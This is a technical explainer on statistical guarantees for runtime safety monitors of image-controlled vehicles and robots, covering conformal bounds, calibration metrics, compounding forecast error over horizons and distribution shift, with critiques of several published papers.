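The bound holds if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. When the new difference is ranked with the nine old ones, it is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It exceeds the eighth old difference only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%. This probability is the same however bad the predictor is, but a bad predictor produces large differences and therefore a very low bound. For 90% confidence, the monitor would have to subtract the largest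 difference, 30 centimetres. For 95%, engineers would need at least 19 runs.

The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets. For a given set of nine runs, the bound could easily hold for 68% or 92% of new windows. With 1,000 calibration runs, the share would typically be within about one percentage point of 80%.

The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. If 80% of windows are on straights and 20% are in bends, a bound that always holds on straights and never in bends meets the 80% guarantee, although it is useless where the car is most likely to leave the track. As Barber notes, earlier work proved that no distribution-free method with intervals of finite length can guarantee coverage for each input separately.

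### Bounds on a predicted safety margin

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* credits the use of conformal lower bounds for runtime monitoring to a 2023 paper by Lars Lindemann and colleagues. The monitor predicts the system's margin, which is its distance from violating a fixed rule, then subtracts the conformal bound and declares the run safe if the result is positive. For a rule that covers a whole trajectory, the margin is the smallest distance to a violation at any step, so engineers need only one bound for the trajectory instead of one for each step.

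A fixed subtraction treats all situations alike, although the margin is usually easier to predict on a straight than in a bend. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2023) therefore trains a network to predict a range for each state. For a target of 90%, the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the margin over possible futures. Calibration then widens or narrows the range by the same amount at both ends and in all states. If the whole range is above zero, the monitor declares the state safe.

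They tested this on simulated systems. They simulated 50 futures from each of hundreds or thousands of states for calibration, and 500 futures from each new state for testing. For a heated tank, the ranges contained 90.5% of the margins and were only 9% wider, on average, than the ranges that contained 90% of the simulated margins. The monitor classified 99% of the test states correctly and classified the rest as uncertain.

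For a system that delivers anaesthetic, the ranges contained 88% of the margins but were on average 2.7 times as wide as necessary, so they must have been far too wide in some states and too narrow or misplaced in others. In 2.5% of the states, the monitor also declared the state safe although about 5% or more of the futures from it led to a violation. Overall coverage close to 90% would not have revealed either problem.

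Cairoli and colleagues sought a range that contains the margin with the chosen probability from any given state. The conformal step guarantees this only on average over states, as in the example with straights and bends, but they describe the guarantee as holding for each state.

Cairoli and colleagues also overstate what their rule for combining two monitors guarantees. Suppose one monitor gives a 90% range for the distance to the track edge, and another gives a 90% range for the distance to the next car. Whether the car is safe depends on the smaller distance. They claim that the union of the two ranges contains this smaller distance at least 90% of the time. This is false if, for example, both ranges run from 0 to 1 metre, the car ends up 1 metre off the track in 10% of runs, it overlaps the other car by 1 metre in a different 10%, and both distances are 0.5 metres in the rest. Each range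 is then correct 90% of the time, but the smaller distance is outside both ranges in 20% of runs.

The general guarantee for the union is therefore only 80%. In the reported tests with two rooms of a simulated heating system, the unions did better than this worst case and contained 92% to 94% of the margins. The paper's other method avoids this problem because it combines the two predictions first and then calibrates the result as a single margin.

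Guarantees also differ in which moments they cover. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring* distinguishes a bound that holds with 90% probability at a random moment of a run from one that holds with 90% probability at all moments of the run together. The first kind could fail briefly in every run. The paper tested both kinds on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, drawn as small bird's-eye images. Its monitors estimate whether a rule held over the last few steps instead of predicting the future, but the guarantee works in the same way. For one rule, the monitor could declare 85% of moments safe with the first kind of bound and 52% with the second.

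All these results require the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable. If engineers calibrate the monitor in summer and the car then drives in snow, the results no longer apply, and the engineers need a robust or adaptive version of the method.

### Three guarantees that sound alike

A conformal lower bound with 95% confidence may sound as if only 5% of the runs that the monitor declares safe will fail. The bound guarantees something weaker. If a run fails after the monitor has declared it safe, the lower bound was positive and the true margin negative, so the bound was wrong. This happens in at most 5% of all runs. Papers on monitoring use three different probabilities that are easy to confuse:

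- the joint probability that a run is unsafe and the monitor declares it safe,
- the probability that the monitor gives no alarm if the run is unsafe,
- the probability that the run is unsafe if the monitor gives no alarm.

Suppose the joint probability that the monitor declares a run safe and the run fails is at most 5%. If the monitor declares half of all runs safe, up to 0.05 / 0.50 = 10% of those runs can fail. If it declares only a tenth of runs safe, up to half of those can fail. And if only 2% of all runs fail, a monitor that declares every run safe meets the 5% guarantee without detecting any failures.

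Engineers can guarantee the second probability by calibrating on failed runs only. For example, with 19 failed runs, they can set the alarm threshold just above the highest safety score among them. If failed runs are exchangeable, a new one has at most a 1 in 20 chance of triggering no alarm. This holds whatever the failure rate, but a monitor that raises an alarm in every run also meets the guarantee.

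Converting the second probability into the third requires the failure rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 runs fail, and the monitor misses 5% of the failures and raises an alarm in 20% of the safe runs. It misses 10 of the 200 failed runs and stays silent in 7,840 of the 9,800 safe runs, so the probability of failure after silence is 10 / 7,850, or 0.13%. If 20% of runs failed instead, the same monitor would miss 100 failures and stay silent in 6,400 safe runs, so the probability would be 1.5%.

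The Waymo results show how much the three can differ. The first column below is for the rule for which the monitor declared 85% of moments safe. The second is for another rule and a more cautious baseline monitor, which splits its permitted error over many steps. Both used a 90% bound at a random moment. The joint probabilities follow from the other published figures.

| | First monitor | Second monitor |
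|---|---|---|
| Moments declared safe | 85.0% | 0.1% |
| Unsafe and declared safe | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| Declared safe, if unsafe | 31.9% | 0.1% |
| Unsafe, if declared safe | 1.5% | 24.1% |

Both joint probabilities are far below the permitted 10%, but the first monitor misses nearly a third of the unsafe moments, and about a quarter of the second monitor's "safe" calls are wrong. The last figure is uncertain because 0.1% of the roughly 50,000 test moments is only about 50, and many of those may come from the same few recordings.

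The fallback decision depends on the third probability, which is conditional on the monitor's report. With a threshold of 0.98, at most 2% of the runs that the monitor declares safe may fail. If it declares half of all runs safe, a joint guarantee must limit the runs that are declared safe and then fail to 1% of all runs, which takes at least 99 calibration runs. Binning bounds the third probability directly, because it counts the outcomes of windows with the same report.

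### A conformal interval for the safety probability

Mao and colleagues build their interval predictor with a conformal method. Their stated aim is for the interval to contain the true probability for the recent images with 95% confidence. Barber's theorem shows that, without further assumptions, only a wide interval can guarantee this.

The method repeatedly draws N held-out windows at random, with replacement, from each equal-count bin. For each resample, it calculates the gap between the average reported probability and the fraction of windows that were safe. It then sorts the gaps and picks one near the 95% point, using the same rule as split conformal prediction. If this gap is 0.04, a reported probability of 0.90 becomes an interval from 0.86 to 0.94.

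The average bound across the bins was 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart-pole and 0.063 for the donkey car. On test data, the bounds contained 96.2%, 96.1% and 98.5% of the calibration errors. Mao and colleagues conclude that robots can use the intervals reliably for planning and other tasks while they run.

The theorem behind the method is correct, but it only covers averages within a bin. If someone draws another N windows from the same bin, the gap between their average report and their safe fraction has a 95% probability of staying within the bound. The paper partly acknowledges this limit by saying that the guarantee concerns averages within bins and is relative to a fixed data set. But it also says that the interval around a report contains the true probability of safety in 95% of cases, which does not follow from the theorem.

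Suppose the monitor reports 0.90 for every window in a bin, but the true probability of safety is 1.00 for half of the windows and 0.80 for the other half. The average report matches the safe fraction, so the gaps are small. With N = 1,000, the bound is about 0.019, and the interval runs from 0.881 to 0.919. The theorem holds, but the interval does not contain the true probability for any of the windows.

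The width of the interval also depends on N, which engineers can choose freely. For a bin in which every report is 0.90 and 90% of the windows are safe, the bounds are approximately:

| Windows per resample (N) | Bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 |

With N = 1, a resample is a single observation. The gap is 0.10 if the window is safe and 0.90 if it is unsafe, and since 10% are unsafe, the bound must be 0.90. The interval then runs from 0 to 1, much as Barber's theorem would suggest. A larger N narrows the interval only because it averages over more windows. The paper's main text does not give a value for N. A well-calibrated bin with half of its windows safe would have a bound of 0.092 if N were about 110, so N may have been small, or some bins may have had large calibration errors.

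Resampling also can't show how representative a bin is. Suppose a bin holds ten windows, all safe, and the monitor reports 0.99 for each. Every resample has a gap of 0.01, so the bound is 0.01. But after ten safe windows, the failure risk could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The resamples are exchangeable because a computer drew them from the same ten windows, but that doesn't make a new drive exchangeable with those windows.

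The measured coverage shows that bounds from the validation data also held for average errors in the test data, which is useful evidence that the bins were large enough. It does not test the stated aim, because the experiments did not measure the true probability of safety for individual image sequences. The intervals also seem too narrow for that aim. They are 0.08 to 0.18 wide on average, but Barber's result implies that if all true probabilities were between 0.05 and 0.95, any distribution-free 95% interval would have to be at least 0.50 wide on average.

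Simple counting would have worked better for statements about bins. The racing car had 60,000 validation windows, or 6,000 in each of ten bins. If these windows were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true safe fractions of all ten bins within 0.022 of the observed ones, at 95% confidence. This margin is less than a quarter of the average conformal bound, and it applies to new windows from the same source instead of resamples of old ones. The monitor would have to report the bin's observed safe fraction instead of its own score.

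Independence may be the harder condition to meet. Mao and colleagues state that every calibration example comes from an independent trajectory. For the racing car, that would take 420,000 separate runs across all the data sets, which is possible in a simulator. For the donkey car, it seems very unlikely that each of the more than 10,000 labelled images came from a separate drive. If many came from the same drives, the binning guarantee would be weaker too, and engineers would have to calculate it from the number of drives instead of the number of images.

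## How error grows with the length of the horizon

A longer horizon gives the fallback more time to act, but it also makes the monitor's predictions less accurate. The future becomes harder to predict even for a perfect monitor, the errors of an imperfect model compound, and the share of unsafe windows changes. Published results usually don't separate these three effects.

A simple model of the car separates out unpredictability. Suppose that a car on the track leaves it with probability 0.005 at each step, and a car off the track returns with probability 0.02. In the long run, the car is on the track 80% of the time. The monitor knows these numbers and sees where the car is now. The probability that the car will be on the track k steps later is

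0.8 + 0.2 · 0.975ᵏ if it is on the track now, and 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.975ᵏ if it is off.

| Steps | Report if on track now | Report if off track now | Brier score | Chance of staying on throughout, if on track now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.955 | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.951 |
| 60 | 0.844 | 0.625 | 0.152 | 0.740 |
| 180 | 0.802 | 0.792 | 0.160 | 0.406 |

Every reported probability is exactly right, so the ECE is zero at all three horizons. At 180 steps, however, the monitor reports almost the same probability wherever the car is. Its Brier score there is no better than it would be if it always reported 0.80, and improving the model would not help.

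The last column shows that the share of unsafe windows rises with the horizon. Among windows that start on the track, 5% include a departure within 10 steps and 59% within 180. This rise alone will change any score that depends on how common failures are.

### Errors in the predicted state

Many forecasters work step by step. They predict the next state, treat the prediction as if it were the true state, and predict the one after that. Let ε be the largest error that the model makes in one step from a true state, and let L be the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two states in one step. If the prediction is off by eₜ after t steps, the model turns this gap into at most L·eₜ and adds a new error of at most ε:

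eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + ε.

Starting from an error of zero and repeating this H times gives

error after H steps ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound is:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

If L is below 1, old errors fade and the total levels off, but if L is above 1, the oldest errors grow fastest. An upright pole on a cart is an example of L above 1, because a small difference in its lean becomes larger at the next step.

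The bound limits how far ahead a forecast can establish safety. If distances are in metres and the predicted path stays at least 0.3 metres inside the track edge, the car is certain to stay on the track as long as the bound is below 0.3. With L = 0.9, the bound stays below 0.3 at any horizon. With L = 1, it does so for 29 steps, and with L = 1.1, for only 14 steps, or 0.7 seconds at 20 images a second.

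*Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) states the same bound with L as the stretching factor of the true system. The derivation works with either the true system's factor or the model's if ε also covers the model's errors at the states it predicts. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the learned model's factor is central to multi-step error, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes constraining that factor during training to reduce compounding. But if the real system stretches differences and the constraint prevents the model from doing so, the model must make larger one-step errors.

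Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how errors grow by simulating a system with three state variables and varying its eigenvalues, which determine whether disturbances die out (below 1) or grow (above 1). They trained neural networks to predict the system one step at a time. For clearly stable systems, the error soon levelled off. As the eigenvalues approached 1, it rose steeply, and above 1 it diverged too fast to plot. The system's dynamics affected the error more than any other factor they studied, including network design.

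Much of that error, however, came from the random commands rather than from compounding model error. The commands' effect on the system differed from run to run, so no network could have learned it. When Lambert and colleagues set the commands to zero, the error fell by a factor of about 100.

The bound can also be extremely loose. For example, in one two-variable system, each variable shrinks to 0.9 of its value at every step and the second is also added to the first. All disturbances eventually die out, but a single step can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.53. With an error of 0.01 at each step, the bound after 50 steps is over 30 million, but tracking the errors through the equations shows that the total never exceeds 1.1. An engineer who knows the equations should therefore calculate the combined effect of many steps instead of repeatedly multiplying by the worst growth factor for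 a single step.

### Errors in the probability

A half-metre error in the predicted position is harmless in the middle of the track, but at the edge it can turn a correct report of 0 into a 1. If the model predicts a probability distribution over next states, engineers can bound the error in the safety probability itself.

This bound uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the model's distribution for the next step is within a total variation of d of the true one, whatever the current state, then the probability of any event over H steps is wrong by at most

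1 − (1 − d)ᴴ.

Suppose the model and the true system start from the same state. If the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is at most d at every step, their random draws can be paired so that both take the same step with probability at least 1 − d. The two runs are then identical for all H steps with probability at least (1 − d)ᴴ, and one can be safe while the other is unsafe only if they diverge.

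Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a more general bound that requires the two models' states to match only approximately. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general, because if one system never fails and the other fails with probability d at each step, their failure probabilities over H steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − d)ᴴ.

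The bound is never more than H·d, so it can't explode like the state error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* calls error that grows with the square of the horizon a major issue, but that rate applies to quantities summed over the steps, such as total reward. If the error at step t can reach t·d, the total error over H steps can grow roughly with H². The safety probability concerns a single event, so its error grows at most in proportion to H.

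Even so, d must be very small at each step. Keeping the error within 0.01 over a five-second horizon of 100 steps requires a d of about 0.0001. If d is 0.001, the error bound is 0.095, which is far too large for a threshold of 0.98.

The bound is also uninformative for forecasters that output a single future state, such as the image-based forecasters of Mao and colleagues. If the predicted state is off by even a millimetre, the total variation is 1, because the forecast puts all its probability on a state that doesn't occur.

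Engineers who group similar states before comparing two models can miss large errors. Suppose that 101 states have failure probabilities of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 at the next step. Neighbouring states differ by only 0.01, so a test that merges all states linked through such neighbours puts the whole chain in one group. Two starting states then look equivalent even if one leads to the safest state in the chain and the other to the most dangerous, which makes their failure probabilities over two steps 0 and 1. Bian and Abate use a chain like this to show that a weaker definition of closeness from earlier work gives no useful bound, however small the permitted difference.

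In ordinary cases the error can be well below the bound. In the paper's example, a travel agent wants to know the probability of two consecutive rainy days in the next three. A model that divides humidity into 1,000 levels gives 0.3654, and the exact answer is 0.3658. The bound is 0.003, about seven times the actual error.

### An error that peaks and then shrinks

The bound keeps rising with the horizon, but the actual error may not. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.001 at each step, and the monitor's model assumes 0.0005. The true probability of staying safe for H steps is 0.999ᴴ, and the monitor reports 0.9995ᴴ.

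| Steps | True probability | Report | Overstatement | Bound for d = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.951 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.606 | 0.239 | 0.394 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.918 |

The overstatement peaks at 0.25 after about 1,390 steps. It then shrinks because the probability of safe operation approaches zero at either failure rate as the horizon grows.

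The monitor's error does the most harm at horizons of 21 to 40 steps, although it overstates the probability of safe operation there by at most 0.02. With the earlier threshold of 0.98, the fallback should take over for any horizon above 20 steps, but the reported probability stays above the threshold up to 40 steps, so the monitor leaves the controller in charge. The overstatement is largest at 1,390 steps, where it reaches 0.25, but it does not affect the decision to hand over because the true and reported probabilities are both far below the threshold.

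### Reports for several horizons have to agree

A car's monitor might report the probability of staying safe throughout the next 60 steps and throughout the next 120. The second probability can't be higher than the first. Reports of 0.90 for 60 steps and 0.93 for 120 would imply a probability of −0.03 that the first failure occurs between steps 61 and 120.

A monitor that calculates both numbers from one model avoids this contradiction. Two separately trained networks may not, because each has its own weights, training sample and recalibration curve, and is trained without reference to the other.

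The contradiction can appear even if both networks are perfectly calibrated. Suppose that half of the windows are easy and half are hard:

| Windows | True, 60 steps | Report, 60 steps | True, 120 steps | Report, 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hard | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The 60-step network can't distinguish the two groups, but it is calibrated because it always reports their average probability of safe operation. The 120-step network can distinguish them, so it reports a higher probability on easy windows, even though its horizon is longer. Both networks would pass a calibration test.

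When the 120-step report is higher than the 60-step one, it can be lowered to match. On the easy windows, this would replace a correct 0.95 with 0.90. Raising the 60-step report to 0.95 instead would bring it closer to the truth, but could create an overstatement if the 120-step network were the one at fault. If neither monitor overstates the probability of safe operation, the lower of the two reports won't overstate it either.

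Engineers can also design a predictor so that its answers for different horizons can't contradict each other. A single network could output the probability h₁ of failing in the first 60 steps and the probability h₂ of failing in the next 60 if the first 60 were safe. The probability of staying safe for 120 steps is then (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂), which can't exceed 1 − h₁, the probability of staying safe for 60. Predicting the time of the first failure would give consistent answers for every horizon too. Mao and colleagues tried predictors that output this time directly, but these predictors performed poorly, apparently because the task was too complex for the networks to learn.

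None of this applies to the main predictors of Mao and colleagues, because they predict safety at the last step of the horizon, and the probability of being safe at that step can rise as the horizon grows.

### Results on three image-controlled systems

Mao and colleagues tested their predictors at three horizons each on the racing car, the cart-pole and the donkey car. Eight network designs took part, four direct and four composite (with a separate forecaster and evaluator). The results for the direct convolutional network, a standard image-recognition design, were:

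| System | Steps | F1 | Missed failures | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.0 | 27% | 0.008 |
| | 120 | 79.5 | 39% | 0.009 |
| | 180 | 73.8 | 54% | 0.009 |
| Cart-pole | 10 | 99.7 | 8% | 0.003 |
| | 20 | 94.5 | 28% | 0.003 |
| | 30 | 95.2 | 34% | 0.006 |
| Donkey car | 30 | 89.0 | 26% | 0.029 |
| | 60 | 83.7 | 37% | 0.061 |
| | 90 | 77.2 | 43% | 0.075 |

The F1 score measures the quality of the labels "safe" and "unsafe". If TP is the number of safe windows that the predictor calls safe, it equals

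F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + missed failures + false alarms),

here multiplied by 100. A perfect predictor scores 100. The score depends on how common safe windows are. A predictor that always says "safe" scores 97 if 95% of windows are safe, but only 67 if half are. Part of the decline in F1 could therefore come from a change in the share of safe windows, which Mao and colleagues say varies with the horizon.

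The missed-failure rate is easier to compare across horizons because it covers only unsafe windows. For the racing car, it doubled between 60 and 180 steps, and at 180 steps the network misclassified more than half of the unsafe windows as safe. These predictions come from networks trained on rebalanced data. A fallback threshold of 0.98 on a recalibrated probability would catch more of the failures but also cause more false alarms.

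Despite this decline, the racing car's ECE after recalibration stayed below 0.01, because recalibration compares the scores with outcomes at the same horizon. If a score of 0.9 is followed by a safe outcome 97% of the time at 60 steps and 70% at 180, the recalibrated probabilities are 0.97 and 0.70, and both are correct. As in the two-state model at the start of this section, the probabilities move closer to the overall share of safe outcomes as the images become less informative, but ECE doesn't measure this loss of information.

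The loss of accuracy at longer horizons should raise the Brier score, but the racing car's score after recalibration was 0.131, 0.107 and 0.127 at the three horizons, with no clear trend. A change in the share of unsafe windows could hide the loss by changing the score's uncertainty term. The figures may also be wrong, as some other Brier scores in the same table are impossibly low. The donkey car's score doubled from 0.108 to 0.216.

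The donkey car's calibration also got worse with the horizon, with ECE rising from 0.029 at 30 steps to 0.075 at 90. One likely reason is that it had less data. The racing car had 60,000 windows for recalibration, while the donkey car had little more than 10,000 labelled images in total, which Mao and colleagues divided into four sets. If the test set had 2,500 independent windows, sorted into ten bins, a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance. Chance could therefore explain much of the error at 30 steps but not the error at 90.

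The raw scores deteriorated more. Before recalibration, the same network's ECE on the donkey car rose from 0.066 at 30 steps to 0.280 at 90. A recalibration curve fitted at one horizon should therefore not be used at another. Engineers who use a formula to correct for rebalanced training data also need the natural safe rate for each horizon.

The published coverage plot for the conformal intervals described earlier uses a horizon of 18 steps, a tenth of the racing car's longest, so it doesn't show whether the intervals remain reliable at 180 steps.

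### Whether composite predictors hold up better

Mao and colleagues expected direct predictors to do well at short horizons and lose to composite ones at long horizons, and they conclude that the results support this. Averages over the four designs of each type give a more mixed picture:

| | Racing car | Cart-pole | Donkey car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of F1 from shortest to longest horizon, direct | 12.9 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
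| Same, composite | 17.5 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Best F1 at longest horizon, direct | 75.1 | 95.2 | 77.2 |
| Same, composite | 79.0 | 95.2 | 77.2 |
| Missed failures at longest horizon, direct | 47% | 36% | 42% |
| Same, composite | 35% | 36% | 42% |

Composite predictors clearly declined more slowly than direct predictors only on the donkey car. On the racing car, they lost more F1 on average than direct predictors, and at 180 steps three of the four scored below every direct predictor. The fourth compresses each image into a sequence of codes from a fixed list and forecasts with a transformer. It had the highest F1 on the racing car at all three horizons, so its advantage there isn't specific to long horizons. It lost 15.5 points between 60 and 180 steps, more than any direct predictor.

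On the racing car at 180 steps, the four composite predictors missed fewer failures than the direct ones, 34% to 36% compared with 43% to 54%. But three of the four had a lower F1 on the same test, so they must have raised more false alarms. They may label more windows unsafe without being better at identifying danger, and a direct predictor with a stricter threshold might do as well.

Mao and colleagues also report that composite predictors missed fewer failures than direct ones on the donkey car. This is mostly true at 60 steps, where three of the four composite predictors missed fewer than any direct predictor. At 30 steps, all four missed more than any direct predictor, and at 90 steps the two groups' averages are almost equal.

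The table may contain a copying error. On the donkey car, the direct convolutional network and the best composite predictor have identical F1 scores to two decimal places at both 60 and 90 steps, although their missed-failure rates differ. The table also gives only one value for each design and horizon, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the same network again.

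### Forecasting step by step or in one jump

A forecaster can avoid using its own predictions as inputs by predicting the end of the horizon directly. Asadi, Kim and colleagues proposed a model that takes a whole sequence of actions and predicts the result, and reported that it led to better choices of action than a one-step model (*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, 2019). The forecaster in Mao and colleagues' composite predictors also maps past latent states to a sequence of states ending at the horizon, so their results don't directly test step-by-step forecasting.

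Forecasting a later state in one jump avoids amplifying errors at every step, but the network then has to learn a more complicated relationship. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the approaches mathematically for stable linear systems. It proves that step-by-step forecasting has the lowest error when the forecaster sees the complete state and the data set is large. A one-step model trained on its multi-step errors comes second, and separate models for each step of the horizon come last.

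Their formulas show how much this matters for a system with a single variable that shrinks by a factor a at each step and receives random noise. The table gives the extra squared error of a jump caused by limited data, as a multiple of the same error for step-by-step forecasting:

| | 5 steps ahead | 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 1.3 | 6.3 |

With a = 0.5, the ratio is already about 23 at five steps. The step-by-step model estimates 0.5 and raises it to the fifth power, so a small error in the estimate almost disappears. The jump estimates the result, 0.03, directly from data in which five steps of noise nearly hide it. The absolute difference may still be small. With 1,000 observations, the jump's extra squared error is only about 0.002, compared with 1.3 from the noise itself.

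The order reverses when part of the state is missing and the forecaster uses only the latest observation. Somalwar and colleagues prove that, with plentiful data, the jump then has the lowest error and the ordinary one-step model has the highest. One of their examples is the two-variable system from earlier in this section, with the second variable hidden and some noise in the readings of the first. The best one-step forecast multiplies the current reading by 0.989. Over 50 steps, the one-step model therefore predicts 57% of the current reading, while the best jump forecast for that horizon is 3%.

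A single camera frame has the same problem, because it doesn't show the car's speed. Several frames would give a step-by-step model much of the missing information, so the advantage of predicting in one jump depends on how much is still missing.

Li and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks on four simulated bodies that run, walk or hop. Their model compresses up to 100 future actions into a short list of numbers and predicts the final state in one pass. Its competitors were a model trained on horizons of only a few steps and a simulator that uses the physics of rigid bodies. On a humanoid with a trained controller, the mean squared errors were:

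| Steps | One jump | Trained on short horizons | Physics-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 28.5 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 49.5 | 17.5 |
| 200 | 7.8 | 51.0 | 20.4 |

The jump was not always more accurate than the physics-based simulator. With random actions, the simulator was more accurate at 200 steps for one of the other bodies, and the two were practically equal for the hopping one. The jump also became unreliable beyond its training horizon in some cases. With a trained controller, its error for the hopping body rose from 0.27 at 100 steps to 2.7 at 200.

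Li and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the training target. Ordinary one-step training weights every step equally, although in a system that amplifies differences, errors in the early steps affect the final outcome most. When they retrained the short-horizon model on long horizons, it also improved significantly.

These models take future actions as input, but a monitor doesn't have them, because the controller will choose its commands in response to images that don't exist yet. A monitor would have to forecast the commands as well, or learn from runs with the same controller. To report the probability of staying safe throughout the horizon, the model would also have to predict the smallest safety margin along the way, or whether the system stays safe, instead of the final state.

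### Sharing an error allowance over many steps

A monitor can also forecast the position at every step and put an error bound around each forecast. Suppose all the bounds over 100 steps should hold in at least 95% of runs. The simplest method divides the 5% allowance equally, so each bound may fail in at most 0.05% of runs. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most 100 × 0.05% = 5%, however the errors are related.

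Dividing the allowed failure rate among the steps of the horizon takes a lot of data. With split conformal prediction, a failure rate of 0.05% per step requires at least 1,999 calibration runs. With 1,000 runs, a total allowance of 5% would cover only 50 steps. Engineers can instead record the largest error in each run and calibrate a single bound on those values. If the largest error in a run is within the bound, so are all the others, and 19 calibration runs are enough for 95% confidence.

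How much the single bound narrows the margin depends on whether the errors move together. If they are normally distributed with the same standard deviation at each step, and only errors in the dangerous direction matter, the limits are:

| Method | Bound, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Equal split over 100 steps | 3.29 |
| Largest error, independent steps | 3.28 |
| Largest error, same error at every step | 1.64 |

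Splitting the allowed failure probability across 100 steps barely widens the bound if the errors are independent, but doubles it if they are identical, because the split allows for 100 separate chances to fail when there is only one. Forecast errors at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so a single bound over the whole horizon should be noticeably narrower for a car.

When errors grow with the horizon, a single bound for all steps is too loose for the early ones. If the typical error is 1 centimetre at the first step and 50 centimetres at the last, the largest error nearly always comes from the end of the run. A bound of about a metre would then apply to the first step too, and the monitor couldn't classify a car as safe when it is half a metre from the edge and about to stop.

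Engineers can avoid this by dividing each error by the typical error at its step before taking the largest. If the resulting bound is 2, the monitor allows twice the typical error at each step, which is 2 centimetres at the first step and a metre at the last. Engineers must estimate the typical errors from separate runs, because the conformal guarantee holds only if they fix these values before looking at the calibration errors. A monitor that calibrates the smallest safety margin of the whole run, as described earlier, needs no bounds for individual steps.

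## When conditions differ from the calibration data

A calibration guarantee applies to new windows only if they come from the same source as the calibration windows. Rain, heavier traffic, worn tyres or a dirty lens can cause a distribution shift, a difference between calibration conditions and operating conditions.

Suppose the self-steering car's monitor reports 0.98 for 1,000 calibration windows from a mix of dry and wet roads:

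| Road | Windows | Failures | Safe fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 900 | 9 | 0.99 |
| Wet | 100 | 11 | 0.89 |
| Both | 1,000 | 20 | 0.98 |

The reported probability of 0.98 is exactly right for this mix. If the car then drives only on wet roads and the monitor still reports 0.98 for such windows, 11% of them fail instead of 2%. The controller stays in charge because 0.98 meets the earlier threshold. At a loss of 49 per failure, the total loss over 1,000 wet windows is 5,390, compared with 890 for handing over every time.

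Wet roads are as dangerous here as they were during calibration, but their share has changed. A monitor that could recognise wet roads, and reported 0.99 on dry roads and 0.89 on wet ones, would stay calibrated however often the roads were wet. But it would be wrong if worn tyres raised the risk on wet roads from 11% to 20%, because the calibration data don't reflect that change.

Conformal bounds have the same problem. Suppose there are nine dry windows for every wet one, and a lower bound on the distance to the track edge holds in 90% of all windows. It could hold in 95% of the dry windows but only 45% of the wet ones.

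Lin and colleagues measured such losses in two simulations. In the first, a small car steered through a hallway using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. An ordinary conformal bound with a 90% target held in 92% of windows under familiar conditions and in 72% after the researchers added strong noise to the lidar. In the second, a race car trained with one other vehicle on the track faced up to five, and coverage fell from 83% to 64%. Coverage was below the target even with one other vehicle, possibly because the calibration set contained only about ten windows.

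### Widening the bound in advance

Engineers can make a conformal bound wide enough to hold under every shift up to a chosen size. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for several measures of shift. The simplest is total variation, the measure used earlier to bound the error in the safety probability.

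Let δ be the failure rate that engineers will accept for the bound, and ε the largest shift they want to cover. If the bound fails with probability δ − ε under calibration conditions, it fails with probability at most δ after the shift. Engineers therefore calibrate for the stricter rate. With K calibration runs, sorted by how much the predictor overstated the safety margin, the monitor subtracts the error with rank

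(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up.

In the earlier example with nine calibration runs and 80% confidence, the monitor subtracted the eighth error, 14 centimetres. Covering a shift of 0.10 means subtracting the ninth, 30 centimetres. For any larger shift, the rank exceeds nine and there is no finite bound. With an accepted failure rate of 10%, the requirements are:

| Shift covered (ε) | Rank among 99 runs | Fewest runs needed |
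|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 95 | 19 |
| 0.08 | 98 | 49 |
| 0.09 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.10 | none | no number is enough |

The last row has no solution because a shift of 0.10 could consist entirely of windows in which the bound fails. In the road example, the method can cover an increase in the share of wet windows from 10% to 15%, which is a shift of 0.05, but at any useful confidence level it can't cover a change to wet roads only, which is a shift of 0.90.

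Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the simulated altitude of an F-16 aircraft. The random variation in altitude had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. The robust bound reached the target of 80% coverage, but the ordinary bound did not.
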